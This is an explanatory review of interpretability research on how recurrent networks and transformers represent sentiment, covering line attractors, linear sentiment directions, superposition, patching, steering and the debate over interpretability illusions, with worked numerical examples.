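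Some of these answers may not be mistakes. A person who read a lukewarm sentence about a film followed by "Wonderful" might well change their mind about it. The experiment shows that the final state is heavily weighted towards recent text, but it used all 4,096 units, so it provides little evidence about the sentiment unit in particular.

The unit's final state reflects more than the last few words, however. Adding a single word barely affected the long IMDB reviews, where accuracy stayed above 90 per cent. If the final state had reflected only the ending, one word would have changed the classification of a long review as easily as that of a short one. Donnelly and Roegiest needed about ten words to change the long reviews' classification, which is roughly what a running total would require, since IMDB reviews are about ten times as long as the others.

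Averaging was less accurate on unaltered short texts, and its classifier spread its weight over more units. The two methods shared 30 to 40 per cent of their errors, many of them on sentences with no obvious sentiment words, such as one that describes a film as several famous writers and directors put through a blender.

### Adding up evidence along a line

*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) helped explain how a recurrent network could keep a running total. The team used sentiment labels to train four designs, including LSTMs and the simpler GRU (gated recurrent unit), on reviews from Yelp, IMDB and the treebank. These networks read whole words and had only to output one verdict per review, whereas the 2017 network read bytes and was trained without labels.

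The individual units of a trained LSTM looked inscrutable when plotted, but two or three directions accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in its whole state. The gates in LSTMs and GRUs evidently don't guarantee a unit that stands out on inspection, even if, as conjectured, they encourage a network to store sentiment in a single unit.

The next step was to look for fixed points, which are states that hardly change when the network receives no input. If *F* is the rule that turns the old state *h* and an input *x* into a new state, a fixed point is a state *h*\* with *F*(*h*\*, 0) ≈ *h*\*. A numerical search from states that occurred in real reviews found about 500 such points. They lay close to a single curve, called a line attractor, with positive verdicts at one end and negative ones at the other. Without input, a state pushed off the line drifts back to it and a state on the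 line hardly moves, so position along the line can store a number.

To measure how long that number lasts, Maheswaranathan and colleagues approximated the network near each fixed point by a linear system, in which certain patterns of displacement shrink by a constant factor *λ* with every word. The time constant *τ* = 1/|ln *λ*| is the number of words it takes a pattern to fall to 37 per cent of its size. The slowest pattern had a *τ* of around 1,000 words and pointed along the line. The next two had a *τ* of around 100, and most of the rest faded much faster. Over the length of an average Yelp review, about 175 words, a shift along the line keeps 84 per cent of its size, while a pattern with a *τ* of 100 keeps only 17 per cent.

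Positive words push the network's state one way along the line, negative words push it the other way, and neutral words hardly move it. Maheswaranathan and colleagues concluded that in nearly all cases the network is essentially counting positive and negative words. The accuracies are consistent with this. A "bag of words" classifier, which gives each word a fixed weight and ignores word order, scored 93.37 per cent on Yelp, while the best recurrent network scored 95.84. On IMDB the bag of words beat all four networks. But counting can't explain the best network's advantage on Yelp, and it would misclassify "not bad".

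### How "not" changes the words after it

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) addressed that gap in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*. When they shuffled the words of each Yelp review, accuracy fell by about four points, close to that of a bag-of-words model, so the networks were using some information from word order.

The study began with a toy language. Its ordinary words had values from −2 ("awful") to 2 ("awesome"), "extremely" doubled the value of the next word, and "not" reversed the signs of the next four words. A network trained to report the running total again developed a line attractor. Ordinary words moved the state along the line, but "not" and "extremely" pushed it off the line, into a region where the same word had a different effect.

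Here is how the invented sentence "The soup was not good but the staff were awesome" would go under these rules, with every word of no clear sentiment counted as 0:

| Word | Effect | Total | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| The soup was | 0 | 0 | on the line |
| not | 0 | 0 | pushed off the line |
| good | +1 becomes −1 | −1 | off the line |
| but the staff | 0 | −1 | returning to the line |
| were | 0 | −1 | on the line |
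| awesome | +2 | +1 | further along the line |

A plain count would give +3. If the effect of "not" never wore off, "awesome" would count as −2 and the total would be −3. The network has to keep the −1 for the rest of the text but drop the effect of "not" within a few words. It can do both because movement along the line persists, while movement away from it fades.

In a real network, the effect of a word like "not" fades gradually. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo studied a GRU trained on Yelp reviews and searched the 10,000 most common words for those that most changed the network's response to the next word. They found "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", but also "zero" and "two", which matter before "stars". These words shifted the network's state mostly within a plane, and the shift faded with average time constants of 2.6 words in one direction and 4.3 in the other.

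The effect of a word on the verdict is approximately *v* + *ma*, where *v* is the word's usual effect, *m* is the distance of the state from the line, and *a* is how strongly that distance alters this particular word's effect. (The full version adds up three such *ma* terms.) For example, if "good" has *v* = 1 and *a* = −2, and *m* is 1 just after "not", the effect of "good" in "not good" is 1 − 2 = −1. If "good" comes four words later and *m* fades with a time constant of 4.3, *m* has dropped to 0.39 and the effect is about +0.2. This fading only approximates which words "not" applies to, since they usually come soon after it.

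Two further experiments support this account. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed the off-line component from the state at every step while the GRU was reading. Accuracy fell about as far as it had with shuffled words, while removing random directions had a negligible effect. Because they intervened in the running network and retrained nothing, the result is evidence that the network uses this component. Deleting the sentiment unit from a classifier's input could not provide that kind of evidence. They also added the mechanism to a bag-of-words model, using extra word weights that apply after a modifier and then fade, and similar adjustments for the start and end of a review. This raised the model's accuracy on Yelp from 93.57 to 95.63 per cent, closing 90 per cent of the gap to the GRU.

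The GRU, too, gave extra weight to the end of a review. A sentiment word's effect started large and took about 50 words to settle to its lasting value, so the final words counted for more than they would have in the middle. Padding each review with 50 blank tokens removed this advantage but caused only 20 more errors on the whole Yelp test set. A bias towards recent words can evidently arise even when the training label concerns the whole review.

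### When one line is not enough

A single line suits a task with two answers, but when Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) trained similar networks to predict star ratings, in *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, they found that the resting states formed a plane. One of its dimensions roughly matched sentiment and the other intensity. "Horrible" had a different effect from several uses of "poor", and "okay" counted as evidence for a middling rating. A network that only added up positive and negative words could not represent these differences. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) applies this kind of analysis to networks that identify what a user wants.

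Aitken and colleagues also tested emotions, using short texts labelled with admiration, approval, both or neither, with the four combinations balanced. The network again used two dimensions, although both emotions are positive and a single sentiment score would barely separate them. For three or more mutually exclusive topics, such as sport and politics, the number of dimensions was one less than the number of topics, because only the relative evidence for each topic matters.

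In all these cases, the labels largely determined how many quantities the network tracked. Strong penalties on large weights could reduce the number, but training did not reward distinctions that the labels did not make. A language model has no such labels, and the 2017 network had to predict spelling, grammar and topic as well as sentiment. Aitken and colleagues thought that adding up evidence might be one useful component of a language model but could not be the whole mechanism.

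## The sentiment direction found in transformers in 2023

By 2023 transformers had replaced recurrent networks in most language models. Tigges and colleagues searched several transformers for a direction that represents sentiment, instead of a single unit. They released the work that year as a preprint, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, and published a revised version in 2024. They claim that one direction in the residual stream captures most of the sentiment, with positive text towards one end and negative text towards the other.

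### Why sentiment need not occupy one unit

One can rotate a transformer's residual stream without changing the model's behaviour, so nothing in its design favours storing sentiment in a single coordinate. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls this having no "privileged basis". The directions that Tigges and colleagues found were indeed spread over many coordinates.

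The few unusually large coordinates in trained transformers are an exception. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah suspected that the Adam training algorithm causes them, after ruling out the normalisation step and the limited precision of computer arithmetic. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains how Adam could cause them. If you rotate a network's parameters, train it, and then undo the rotation, plain gradient descent gives the same model as it would without the rotation, but Adam gives a different one. Adam can therefore treat some coordinates differently from others, though a coordinate with large values need not represent anything as meaningful as sentiment.

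A second reason not to expect one unit per property is that a model may represent more properties, or "features", than it has dimensions, which is known as superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated this by training a small network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were nearly always present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

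Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.31, and the others are 144 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.81. If only the first feature is present, with a value of 1, projecting onto the five directions gives 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The last four values are interference, which the network can remove by subtracting 0.31 from every value and replacing negative results with zero. This leaves 0.69 for the first feature and 0 for the rest.

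This fails when certain features occur together. If the first and third are both present, the readings are 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5 and −0.5. The same correction then leaves only the second feature, which was absent. Superposition therefore suits features that rarely occur together.

Spaces with hundreds or thousands of dimensions have far more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Reading the features back is harder than fitting them in. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, reports that a single linear map that recovers every combination of active features needs a width that grows nearly with the square of the number of active features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how much of their toy result carries over to real networks. If it does, projecting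 a token onto a sentiment direction gives its sentiment plus some leakage from unrelated features. Extreme values would then be easier to trust than small ones, which could be mostly leakage.

### Fitting a direction to film reviews

Tigges and colleagues wrote a template for very short reviews: "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is". The adjective and the verb are either both positive, such as "incredible" and "enjoyed", or both negative, such as "horrible" and "hated". They chose the template because even the smallest models they tested could continue it sensibly.

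They fitted each direction to the residual stream at the adjective, using 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives according to the paper's text. But the preprint's word lists have 31 positive and 24 negative adjectives for training, plus 30 for testing. The prompts are identical up to the adjective, and a transformer of this kind can't use later words, so the fitted vectors differ only because of the adjective.

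Call the vector at the adjective *a*, the set of positive prompts *P* and the set of negative prompts *N*. The methods are:

- **Mean difference** subtracts the average negative vector from the average positive one: *d* = (1/|*P*|) Σ *a*ₚ − (1/|*N*|) Σ *a*ₙ.
- **k-means**, with two clusters, ignores the labels. It looks for two centres *c*₀ and *c*₁ that minimise the total squared distance from each vector to its nearer centre, and takes *d* = *c*₁ − *c*₀.
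- **Principal component analysis** also ignores the labels. It takes the unit vector *d* for which the projections *a*·*d* vary most.
- **Logistic regression**, the linear probe used on the 2017 network, gives weights *w*, which are then scaled to length one: *d* = *w*/‖*w*‖.

They also used distributed alignment search, which chooses the direction by its effect on the model's output.

As an example of mean difference, suppose the residual stream had two coordinates, with "good" at (2, 3), "lovely" at (4, 1), "bad" at (−1, 0) and "awful" at (1, −2). The positive average is (3, 2) and the negative average is (0, −1), so the difference is (3, 3), or about (0.71, 0.71) when scaled to length one. Both positive words project to 3.54 on this direction, and both negative words to −0.71. The midpoint is 1.41, so a new word at (0, 1), which projects to 0.71, falls on the negative side although its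 value is above zero. Zero is not the dividing line for real sentiment activations either, so one has to compare them with an average or a threshold before calling them positive or negative.

The methods that ignore labels can fail where mean difference does not. If "good" moved to (1, 4), "lovely" to (5, 0), "bad" to (−2, 1) and "awful" to (2, −3), the two averages and the mean difference would stay the same. But the words would now vary most along (0.71, −0.71), which is unrelated to sentiment, and principal component analysis would return that direction. k-means would group "good" with "bad" and "lovely" with "awful". So when these methods recover sentiment from a list of adjectives, sentiment must be among the largest differences between those adjectives inside the model.

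### How closely the methods agree

Tigges and colleagues compared the directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. These are the results for the first layer of five models:

| Model | Mean difference and logistic regression | Mean difference and k-means | Lowest between any two methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8b | 0.999 | 0.957 | 0.697 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.991 | 0.831 | 0.726 |
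| Qwen-1.8B | 1.000 | 0.699 | 0.585 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.814 | 0.849 | 0.458 |
| StableLM-3B | 0.999 | 0.495 | 0.295 |

In Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, the directions found by any two methods had a cosine similarity of at least 0.70, while a random direction had a cosine similarity of at most 0.017 with any of them. Tigges and colleagues concluded that the methods all give noisy approximations of the same direction.

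That conclusion fits Pythia and GPT-2 small much better than StableLM. A cosine of 0.295 is far above chance, but the angle is still 73 degrees, and only 9 per cent of each direction's squared length lies along the other. In StableLM, k-means agreed much better with principal component analysis (0.797) than with mean difference. As in the altered example, the largest difference among the adjectives may have been partly something other than sentiment.

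The near-perfect agreement between mean difference and logistic regression is also less impressive than it looks. If the classes are equal in size and training starts from zero weights, the first gradient step of logistic regression is exactly along the mean difference. With a few dozen words and thousands of coordinates, later steps may not change that direction much.

### Testing the direction on other words

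A direction fitted to a few dozen adjectives could separate only those adjectives, so Tigges and colleagues tested the k-means clusters on words they had not used for fitting. In GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 12-layer model from 2019, the clusters perfectly classified unseen adjectives up to layer 9 and verbs from layer 1 to layer 11. All the scores for adjectives and verbs are multiples of one-twelfth, so these tests probably used very few words.

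Adverbs were harder to classify. In the prompt "The traveller [adverb] walked to their destination. The traveller felt very", accuracy was 55 per cent at layer 1 and reached 84 per cent at layer 6. In GPT-2 medium it stayed at or below 50 per cent through layer 5 and peaked at 95 per cent at layer 11. Early layers evidently don't place all positive words on the same side of a direction fitted to adjectives, but some middle layers come much closer.

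The broadest test used OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of the web pages in GPT-2's training data. Tigges and colleagues computed the first-layer sentiment activation of tokens from this dataset, divided the range into 20 bands of equal width and drew 20 tokens from each. They then gave GPT-4 each token with about 20 tokens of context and asked it to label the sentiment. Most labels were positive near one end of the range, negative near the other and neutral across the wide middle.

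Extreme values along the direction appeared in phrases about joy, misery and hate, but also in medical phrases ("currently in remission", "a migraine") and around names such as Walt Disney World and Bashar Assad. The direction seems to reflect what words are associated with, even when they are unlike the adjectives in a film review and the writer states no opinion.

To get an accuracy, Tigges and colleagues classified a token as positive if its activation was in the top 0.1 per cent and negative if it was in the bottom 0.1 per cent, and compared the result with GPT-4's labels:

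| Method | GPT-2 small, 2023 preprint | GPT-2 small and Pythia-2.8b, 2024 | Gemma-2B, 2024 | StableLM-3B, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 78% | 86.4% | 92.8% | 77.7% |
| Principal component | 81% | 82.2% | 81.1% | 68.1% |
| Mean difference | 80% | 85.0% | 90.7% | 90.2% |
| Logistic regression | 89% | 90.5% | 88.6% | 90.7% |
| Distributed alignment search | 86% | 80.8% | 92.9% | 83.6% |

The 2024 paper gives the same five figures, from 80.8 to 90.5 per cent, for GPT-2 small and Pythia-2.8b. Two different models are unlikely to match to one decimal place on every method, so one of the labels is probably wrong. The preprint gives different figures for GPT-2 small, so the repeated ones may belong to Pythia. But the GPT-2 small figures could also have changed in a rerun, because the prompt offered GPT-4 three grades of sentiment in the preprint and five in the published paper.

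The two methods that ignore labels did worst on web text in StableLM. This fits the earlier comparison of directions, in which StableLM had the largest gap between the k-means and mean-difference directions.

These accuracies cover only the most extreme two tokens in every thousand, so they don't measure how well the direction ranks the other 998. According to the preprint, the reference labels came from another language model, and a person gave them only a cursory check.

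Tigges and colleagues interpret the wide neutral band as a sign of superposition. If the sentiment direction were perpendicular to every other feature, neutral words should all project to about the same value, whatever else they mean. Overlap with other features would spread those values out, as observed. But a slightly misaligned direction would also spread them out, even without superposition, so the band is weak evidence of superposition.

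### Negation across layers

In the first layer, a token's vector reflects little more than the word itself. Later layers can add information from the words before it, and negation is a good test of whether that information changes the sentiment activation. Tigges and colleagues took the k-means direction from the first layer of GPT-2 small and projected the activations at every layer onto it for the text "You never fail. Don't doubt it. I don't like you." The projections for "fail" and "doubt" were negative in the first couple of layers and turned positive a few layers later, while the projection for "like" went from positive to negative.

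They repeated the measurement on 27 similar examples, comparing the first layer with the tenth. The sign changed in all 27 with the direction found by logistic regression, in 26 with k-means, in 24 with mean difference and in 21 with principal component analysis. The flipped value was usually smaller than the original, with a median size of 86 per cent of the original for logistic regression, 69 per cent for k-means and about 45 per cent for the other two.

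In the recurrent networks described earlier, "not" changed the effect of the next few words. In GPT-2 small, the value at the negated word itself changes from layer to layer, and Tigges and colleagues suspected that particular neurons help change it. Negation can change the value at a word only if it comes before that word. In "The food was good, said nobody", the vector at "good" cannot reflect the last two words, so any correction has to happen at a later token.

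The flips are evidence that the direction tracks more than a fixed score for each word. But the paper doesn't report the same measurement for sentences without a negation, such as "You always fail", so we can't rule out that some values cross the midpoint in later layers for other reasons.

### French text

Tigges and colleagues also projected the opening of *Harry Potter* in French onto a sentiment direction fitted to English adjectives. In the middle layers of a Pythia model, phrases such as "bon à rien" (good-for-nothing) and "gris et triste" (grey and sad) had values that looked right to them. The pattern didn't appear in the first couple of layers, probably because the model splits French words into awkward pieces that it must first combine.

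The French result is the weakest in the preprint. The researchers judged it by eye, gave no score, and noted that none of their models was very good at French. They also warned that such visual checks are prone to illusions. The preprint is inconsistent about the model too, since a caption names Pythia-1.4b, but the appendix names Pythia-2.8b as the smallest model with any hint of this ability.

### What the correlations leave open

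All these tests compare activations with labels or with a reader's judgement. They show that an observer can read sentiment from the residual stream, but they don't show that the model uses the direction or that it stores sentiment only there.

The results also don't show whether the model has one scale from negative to positive or separate directions for the two. Tigges and colleagues found another direction, *x*, that marks words as having sentiment of either kind. If *y* is the sentiment direction, then *p* = *x* + *y* is a direction for positive words and *n* = *x* − *y* is one for negative words. We can also start with *p* and *n* and recover *x* = (*p* + *n*)/2 and *y* = (*p* − *n*)/2. Both descriptions fit the same activations, so Tigges and colleagues considered the distinction ill-defined. They also suspected that the sentiment direction could be split into more specific ones, or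 that it is only the main component shared by several directions that the model uses for different tasks.

### Replications in newer models

In 2025 and 2026 other researchers used similar methods to find sentiment in newer models. *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (2025) trained classifiers on the layers of Llama models. Its results depended on the layer and on the method of combining a text's token vectors.

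*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* fitted classifiers to the average of all the token vectors in a text, using two small Qwen2.5 models. The classifiers labelled 89 and 91 per cent of treebank sentences correctly, and 92 and 93 per cent of tweets. In neutral text, a single component accounted for over 99 per cent of the variation in the activations, so a principal component fitted to ordinary text would capture that component and probably miss sentiment. The dominant component also distorted comparisons between directions. In the smaller model, a positive-to-negative direction built from emotion labels had a cosine of only 0.04 with the mean-difference direction for treebank sentiment. Removing the dominant component from the emotion-based direction raised the cosine to 0.60.

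Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, found a direction without using any positive or negative labels. He wrote about 50 short passages for each of eight emotions and a neutral category, averaged the activations for each category, and took the first principal component of the nine averages. When he used this direction to rank treebank sentences in Llama-3-8B, a randomly chosen positive sentence ranked above a randomly chosen negative one 77 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for a classifier trained on 6,920 labels. The corresponding figures for Qwen3-8B were 79 and 84 per cent.

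This suggests that positive versus negative is the largest difference among texts about these emotions, at least in some layers. The Qwen direction worked near the end of the network but was no better than chance in the middle, and finding the right layer required a search. Using the nine category names instead of passages also gave chance-level results in Llama.

Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of the "single direction" claim in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4o describe 221 events, each with a good and a bad outcome, in four tones and for four audiences. In one event, a restaurant changes a reservation time and either explains the change well or leaves its customers confused. Each positive text therefore has a negative partner about the same event, in the same style. For every pair, they subtracted the negative text's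 vector from the positive text's, then averaged the differences to get the shared sentiment direction.

In versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma, the average difference for a tone or audience had a median cosine of 0.95 to 0.98 with the shared sentiment direction, measured on events not used for fitting. For individual pairs, the direction accounted for only 17 to 30 per cent of the squared length of the difference. If a difference has a length of 10 and the share is 20 per cent, about 4.5 of it lies along the sentiment direction and 8.9 lies at right angles to it. Averaging over many events cancels most of the perpendicular part, so the average difference lies close to the sentiment direction even though individual differences do not.

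Much of the perpendicular part may not be sentiment, because good and bad outcomes require different words. But the wording of particular events doesn't explain all of it. After removing the shared direction, Du and colleagues could still identify the tone of a pair from what remained, beating a strict baseline with shuffled labels by 11 to 36 percentage points. They could also identify the audience, by a margin of 5 to 33 points. The internal difference between good and bad news therefore depends partly on whether the text is formal or casual, and on whether it addresses a specialist or a child.

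## Tests of whether the direction affects the output, 2023 to 2024

To test whether a model uses the sentiment direction, Tigges and colleagues changed the sentiment activation while the model was running and measured the effect on the output. They swapped it between positive and negative texts, removed it from long reviews, and shifted it towards the negative end while the model generated text.

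### Exchanging the sentiment of two texts

Directional patching starts from two prompts of equal length, one positive and one negative. Let *h* be the residual stream at some token in the negative prompt, and *h*⁺ the residual stream at the same position in the positive one. The patch replaces *h* with

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*d*)*d* + (*h*⁺·*d*)*d*

The first subtraction takes out the negative text's component along *d*, and the last term puts in the positive text's component.

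In the last section's invented example, the sentiment direction was about (0.71, 0.71). On this direction, "good" at (2, 3) projected to 3.54 and "awful" at (1, −2) to −0.71, a gap of 4.24. Patching "awful" with the sentiment of "good" adds 4.24 times the direction, or (3, 3), and gives (4, 1). The patch doesn't change the value of "awful" along (0.71, −0.71), at right angles to the sentiment direction. That value stays at 2.12, while the value for "good" is −0.71. The patched vector therefore has the sentiment of "good" and everything else from "awful". If the model then continues the negative prompt with "great", the component along the sentiment direction affected its answer.

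A random direction is a useful control. In a space with thousands of coordinates, two words usually have nearly the same projection onto a random direction, so swapping their projections changes very little.

### Learning a direction from its effect

Directional patching can test a direction from any source. Distributed alignment search (DAS), introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), uses patching to find a direction. It starts with an arbitrary unit vector *θ*, patches along it between paired inputs, and measures how far each answer moves towards the other input's answer. Gradient descent then adjusts *θ* to increase this effect, while the model's weights stay fixed.

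If *L* is the logit difference, DAS looks for the *θ* that maximises the average of

*L*(negative prompt, patched from positive) − *L*(positive prompt, patched from negative)

Mean difference and k-means use only the activations. DAS also uses the model's answers, so it can find a direction that later layers respond to strongly even if positive and negative words differ more along some other direction. But it can also find a direction that changes the answer in a way the model never uses on ordinary text.

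### Results on toy reviews and the treebank

Tigges and colleagues tested their directions in Pythia-1.4b on template reviews with new adjectives. They patched the adjective and the verb, although they had fitted the directions without any verbs. The table gives each method's result in its best layer. The figures for mean difference and principal component analysis come from the preprint, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*.

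| Method | Toy reviews: change in logit difference | Toy reviews: answers flipped | Treebank: change in logit difference | Treebank: answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 109.8% | 100.0% | 47.0% | 53.5% |
| Mean difference | 73.9% | 81.8% | 27.5% | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 71.1% | 86.4% | 30.8% | 16.8% |
| k-means | 67.2% | 72.7% | 22.1% | 14.8% |
| Principal component | 62.7% | 72.7% | 17.8% | 12.3% |
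| Random direction | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

On this scale, a change of 100 per cent means the logit difference has changed sign but kept its size. If the logit difference for a review starts at +3, a change of 50 per cent takes it to 0, where the two answers have equal logits, and 100 per cent takes it to −3. The DAS result of 109.8 per cent would take it to about −3.6, so the wrong answer's lead would be slightly larger than the right answer's had been. The k-means result would take it to about −1, a weaker reversal. A random direction would take it only to 2.98.

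The differences between the simpler methods on toy reviews are small. All the flip rates are multiples of 1/22, so the test probably used about 22 prompts, and logistic regression may have flipped only three more than k-means did.

The treebank is a harder test because people wrote its sentences, while the directions came from a template. Tigges and colleagues took phrases from its test set, asked the model for "Positive" or "Negative", and discarded the 17 per cent that it got wrong. They then paired phrases with the same number of tokens, which gave 460 pairs. Using only correct answers makes a flip easy to interpret, because swapping sentiment can't reverse a distinction that the model didn't make. But it leaves the direction untested on phrases that the model misclassified, which are presumably the hardest.

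DAS flipped 53.5 per cent of these answers by changing one direction in one layer, a result Tigges and colleagues call a remarkable generalization. The simpler methods flipped between 12 and 17 per cent. The rates may be lower than on the toy reviews partly because of how the phrases were paired. The toy reviews always have the adjective in the same place, but two treebank phrases of equal length can have their sentiment words in different places. The patch then replaces a positive word's sentiment activation with a neutral word's, which weakens the sentiment without reversing it.

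Tigges and colleagues found that directions transferred best to the treebank near the middle of the network in GPT-2 small, three sizes of Pythia, Gemma-2B and Qwen-1.8B. If the direction reflected only the sentiment of individual words, one would expect patching to work best in the first or last layer. They speculate that the model forms more abstract concepts in its middle layers.

### Removing the direction from whole reviews

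Tigges and colleagues tested Pythia-2.8b on longer texts, using IMDB film reviews. They chose 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews that the model classified correctly, then ablated the DAS direction at every token in every layer. Accuracy fell from 100 to 57 per cent; guessing would give 50 per cent.

Removing an arbitrary direction would probably not cause such a large loss, since ablating random directions in the same model changed its accuracy on the treebank by less than 1 per cent.

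However, ablating the direction at every layer includes the last layers, where DAS may have found little more than the direction that raises "great" above "terrible" in the output. Removing it there could bring the scores for "Positive" and "Negative" closer together even if the model had represented the review's sentiment correctly. Patching one middle layer avoids this problem because the later layers still have to compute the answer from the changed activation.

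### Steering GPT-2 small

The steering experiment used a single prompt, in which a reviewer loved a film and was about to describe it. Tigges and colleagues added a negative multiple of the sentiment direction to the first layer of GPT-2 small at each step of generation, and GPT-4 labelled the continuations. They became steadily more negative as the multiple grew in magnitude. At −17 they were extremely negative but still fairly coherent.

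In Tigges and colleagues' plot of web text, the first-layer sentiment activations of GPT-2 small run from a little below −4 to a little above 2. If the steering multiples are on the same scale, the strongest one, −17, pushed the model well outside its normal range. The researchers were wary of this, but they took some confidence from the smoothness of the change and from the patching results, which use only values that occur in real prompts.

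Later researchers controlled the strength of the added vector more carefully. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) measures the typical length *R* of the residual stream on neutral text and adds a vector of length *ρR*, where *ρ* is the largest fraction that leaves the model's output coherent and detectably shifts its valence. It also adds vectors of the same length in other directions, to separate the effect of the direction from the effect of the length. Researchers have since also steered models with emotion vectors and measured the effect on the models' choices.

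### Whether one dimension is enough

DAS can also learn a subspace with several dimensions and exchange everything in it. If the model used a second dimension for sentiment, a two-dimensional exchange should work better on new text. In Pythia-1.4b it did not:

| Dimensions exchanged | Toy reviews: change in logit difference | Treebank: change in logit difference | Treebank: answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
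| 1 | 109.8% | 47.0% | 53.5% |
| 2 | 110.4% | 42.8% | 49.0% |
| 3 | 110.2% | 35.9% | 39.4% |

Tigges and colleagues saw the same pattern in GPT-2 small. Adding dimensions improved the score on the film reviews used for training but not on short stories about people's moods. The extra dimensions seem to fit peculiarities of the training prompts, and swapping them in other texts brings in irrelevant information.

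This is evidence that one dimension captures what the template and the treebank have in common, but weaker evidence that the model has only one dimension of sentiment. DAS can find only distinctions that its training prompts contain, and those prompts differ in a few dozen adjectives and a handful of verbs. It was also trained and tested on a single number, the preference for positive over negative answers. Changing a dimension that separates angry complaints from sad ones might not affect that number.

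Du and colleagues found that dimensions other than the sentiment direction can also affect the output. They removed the shared sentiment direction from the difference between good and bad news, then steered Llama with the tone-specific part that remained. In blind comparisons, the steered text matched the intended tone better 92.8 per cent of the time, and 98.7 per cent of the outputs kept the requested sentiment.

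A direction that passes the patching test can also be a composite of other representations. The paper that introduced DAS describes a network trained to decide whether one word entails another. The network's representation of the answer passed the test perfectly, but it could be broken down into representations of the words' identities. DAS also requires researchers to choose the number of dimensions. Boundless DAS, a version described in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns that number during training.

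The sentiment axis also leaves out emotional intensity, the direction that marks words as having sentiment of either kind. As the last section explained, these two axes can be rewritten as a "positive" and a "negative" direction. If the axes are perpendicular and of length one, a word with intensity *a* and sentiment *b* reads *a* + *b* on the "positive" direction and *a* − *b* on the "negative" one. With invented values:

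| Word | Intensity *a* | Sentiment *b* | "Positive" reading | "Negative" reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| dreadful | 3 | −3 | 0 | 6 |
| bittersweet | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| table | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both descriptions need two numbers. The sentiment axis alone gives "bittersweet" and "table" the same value, so it would miss a difference that both pairs of numbers preserve.

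### The objection that patching can open an unused pathway

A month after the sentiment preprint appeared, Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that a successful patch along a learned direction can be misleading, because the direction may change the output through a pathway that the model does not ordinarily use. Nanda supervised both this work and the sentiment study. Atticus Geiger, who led the development of DAS, co-wrote the sentiment study and gave feedback on the objection.

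A patch along a direction can change the answer only if the two inputs have different values along that direction and a change along it affects the output. But a direction can meet these two conditions through different parts of the network.

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies a number *x* to its output. Its three hidden units have the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The output therefore comes entirely from the third unit. The first unit also holds *x*, but it has no effect because it is multiplied by 0. The second could affect the output, but its value is always 0, so they call it dormant.

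Now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which mixes the first two units:

1. The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) for the input 1 and (5, 0, 5) for the input 5.
2. Their projections onto the direction are 0.71 and 3.54, a gap of 2.83.
3. Adding 2.83 times the direction to (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

The patch works perfectly, although the direction doesn't store *x*. The patch takes the difference between the inputs from the first unit, which doesn't affect the output, and uses it to activate the second unit, which is otherwise inactive. The third unit still holds 1, and no input could produce the state (3, 2, 1).

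Makelov and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". The model should answer "Mary", and to do so it tracks which of the two names came first. They used DAS to find one direction for this information in the residual stream at layer 8 (counting from zero) and another in that layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The MLP expands its input to 3,072 hidden units and then compresses the result to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden space have no effect on anything later. Earlier research had found that this MLP contributes little to the task.

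| Place | DAS direction | DAS direction without its unread part | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

These percentages are on a different scale from those of Tigges and colleagues. Here 100 per cent means that the logit difference has fallen to zero, and a complete reversal would be 200 per cent. (In the residual stream, "unread" means unread by the three attention heads that mainly move the name to the end of the sentence.)

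The MLP direction loses most of its effect without the part that doesn't influence the MLP's output, and patching the whole MLP activation doesn't produce the effect at all. Makelov and colleagues found such directions even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. The residual-stream direction passes both checks. The researchers think the residual stream is safer because everything computed for a token is added to it, so earlier information about that token can't bypass the patch. They recommend running DAS there and checking the result by other means.

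### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that such directions are common but object to calling them illusions. They argue that these directions reflect the geometry of a network, because the data vary along some directions, later steps use others, and there is no reason for the two sets to match.

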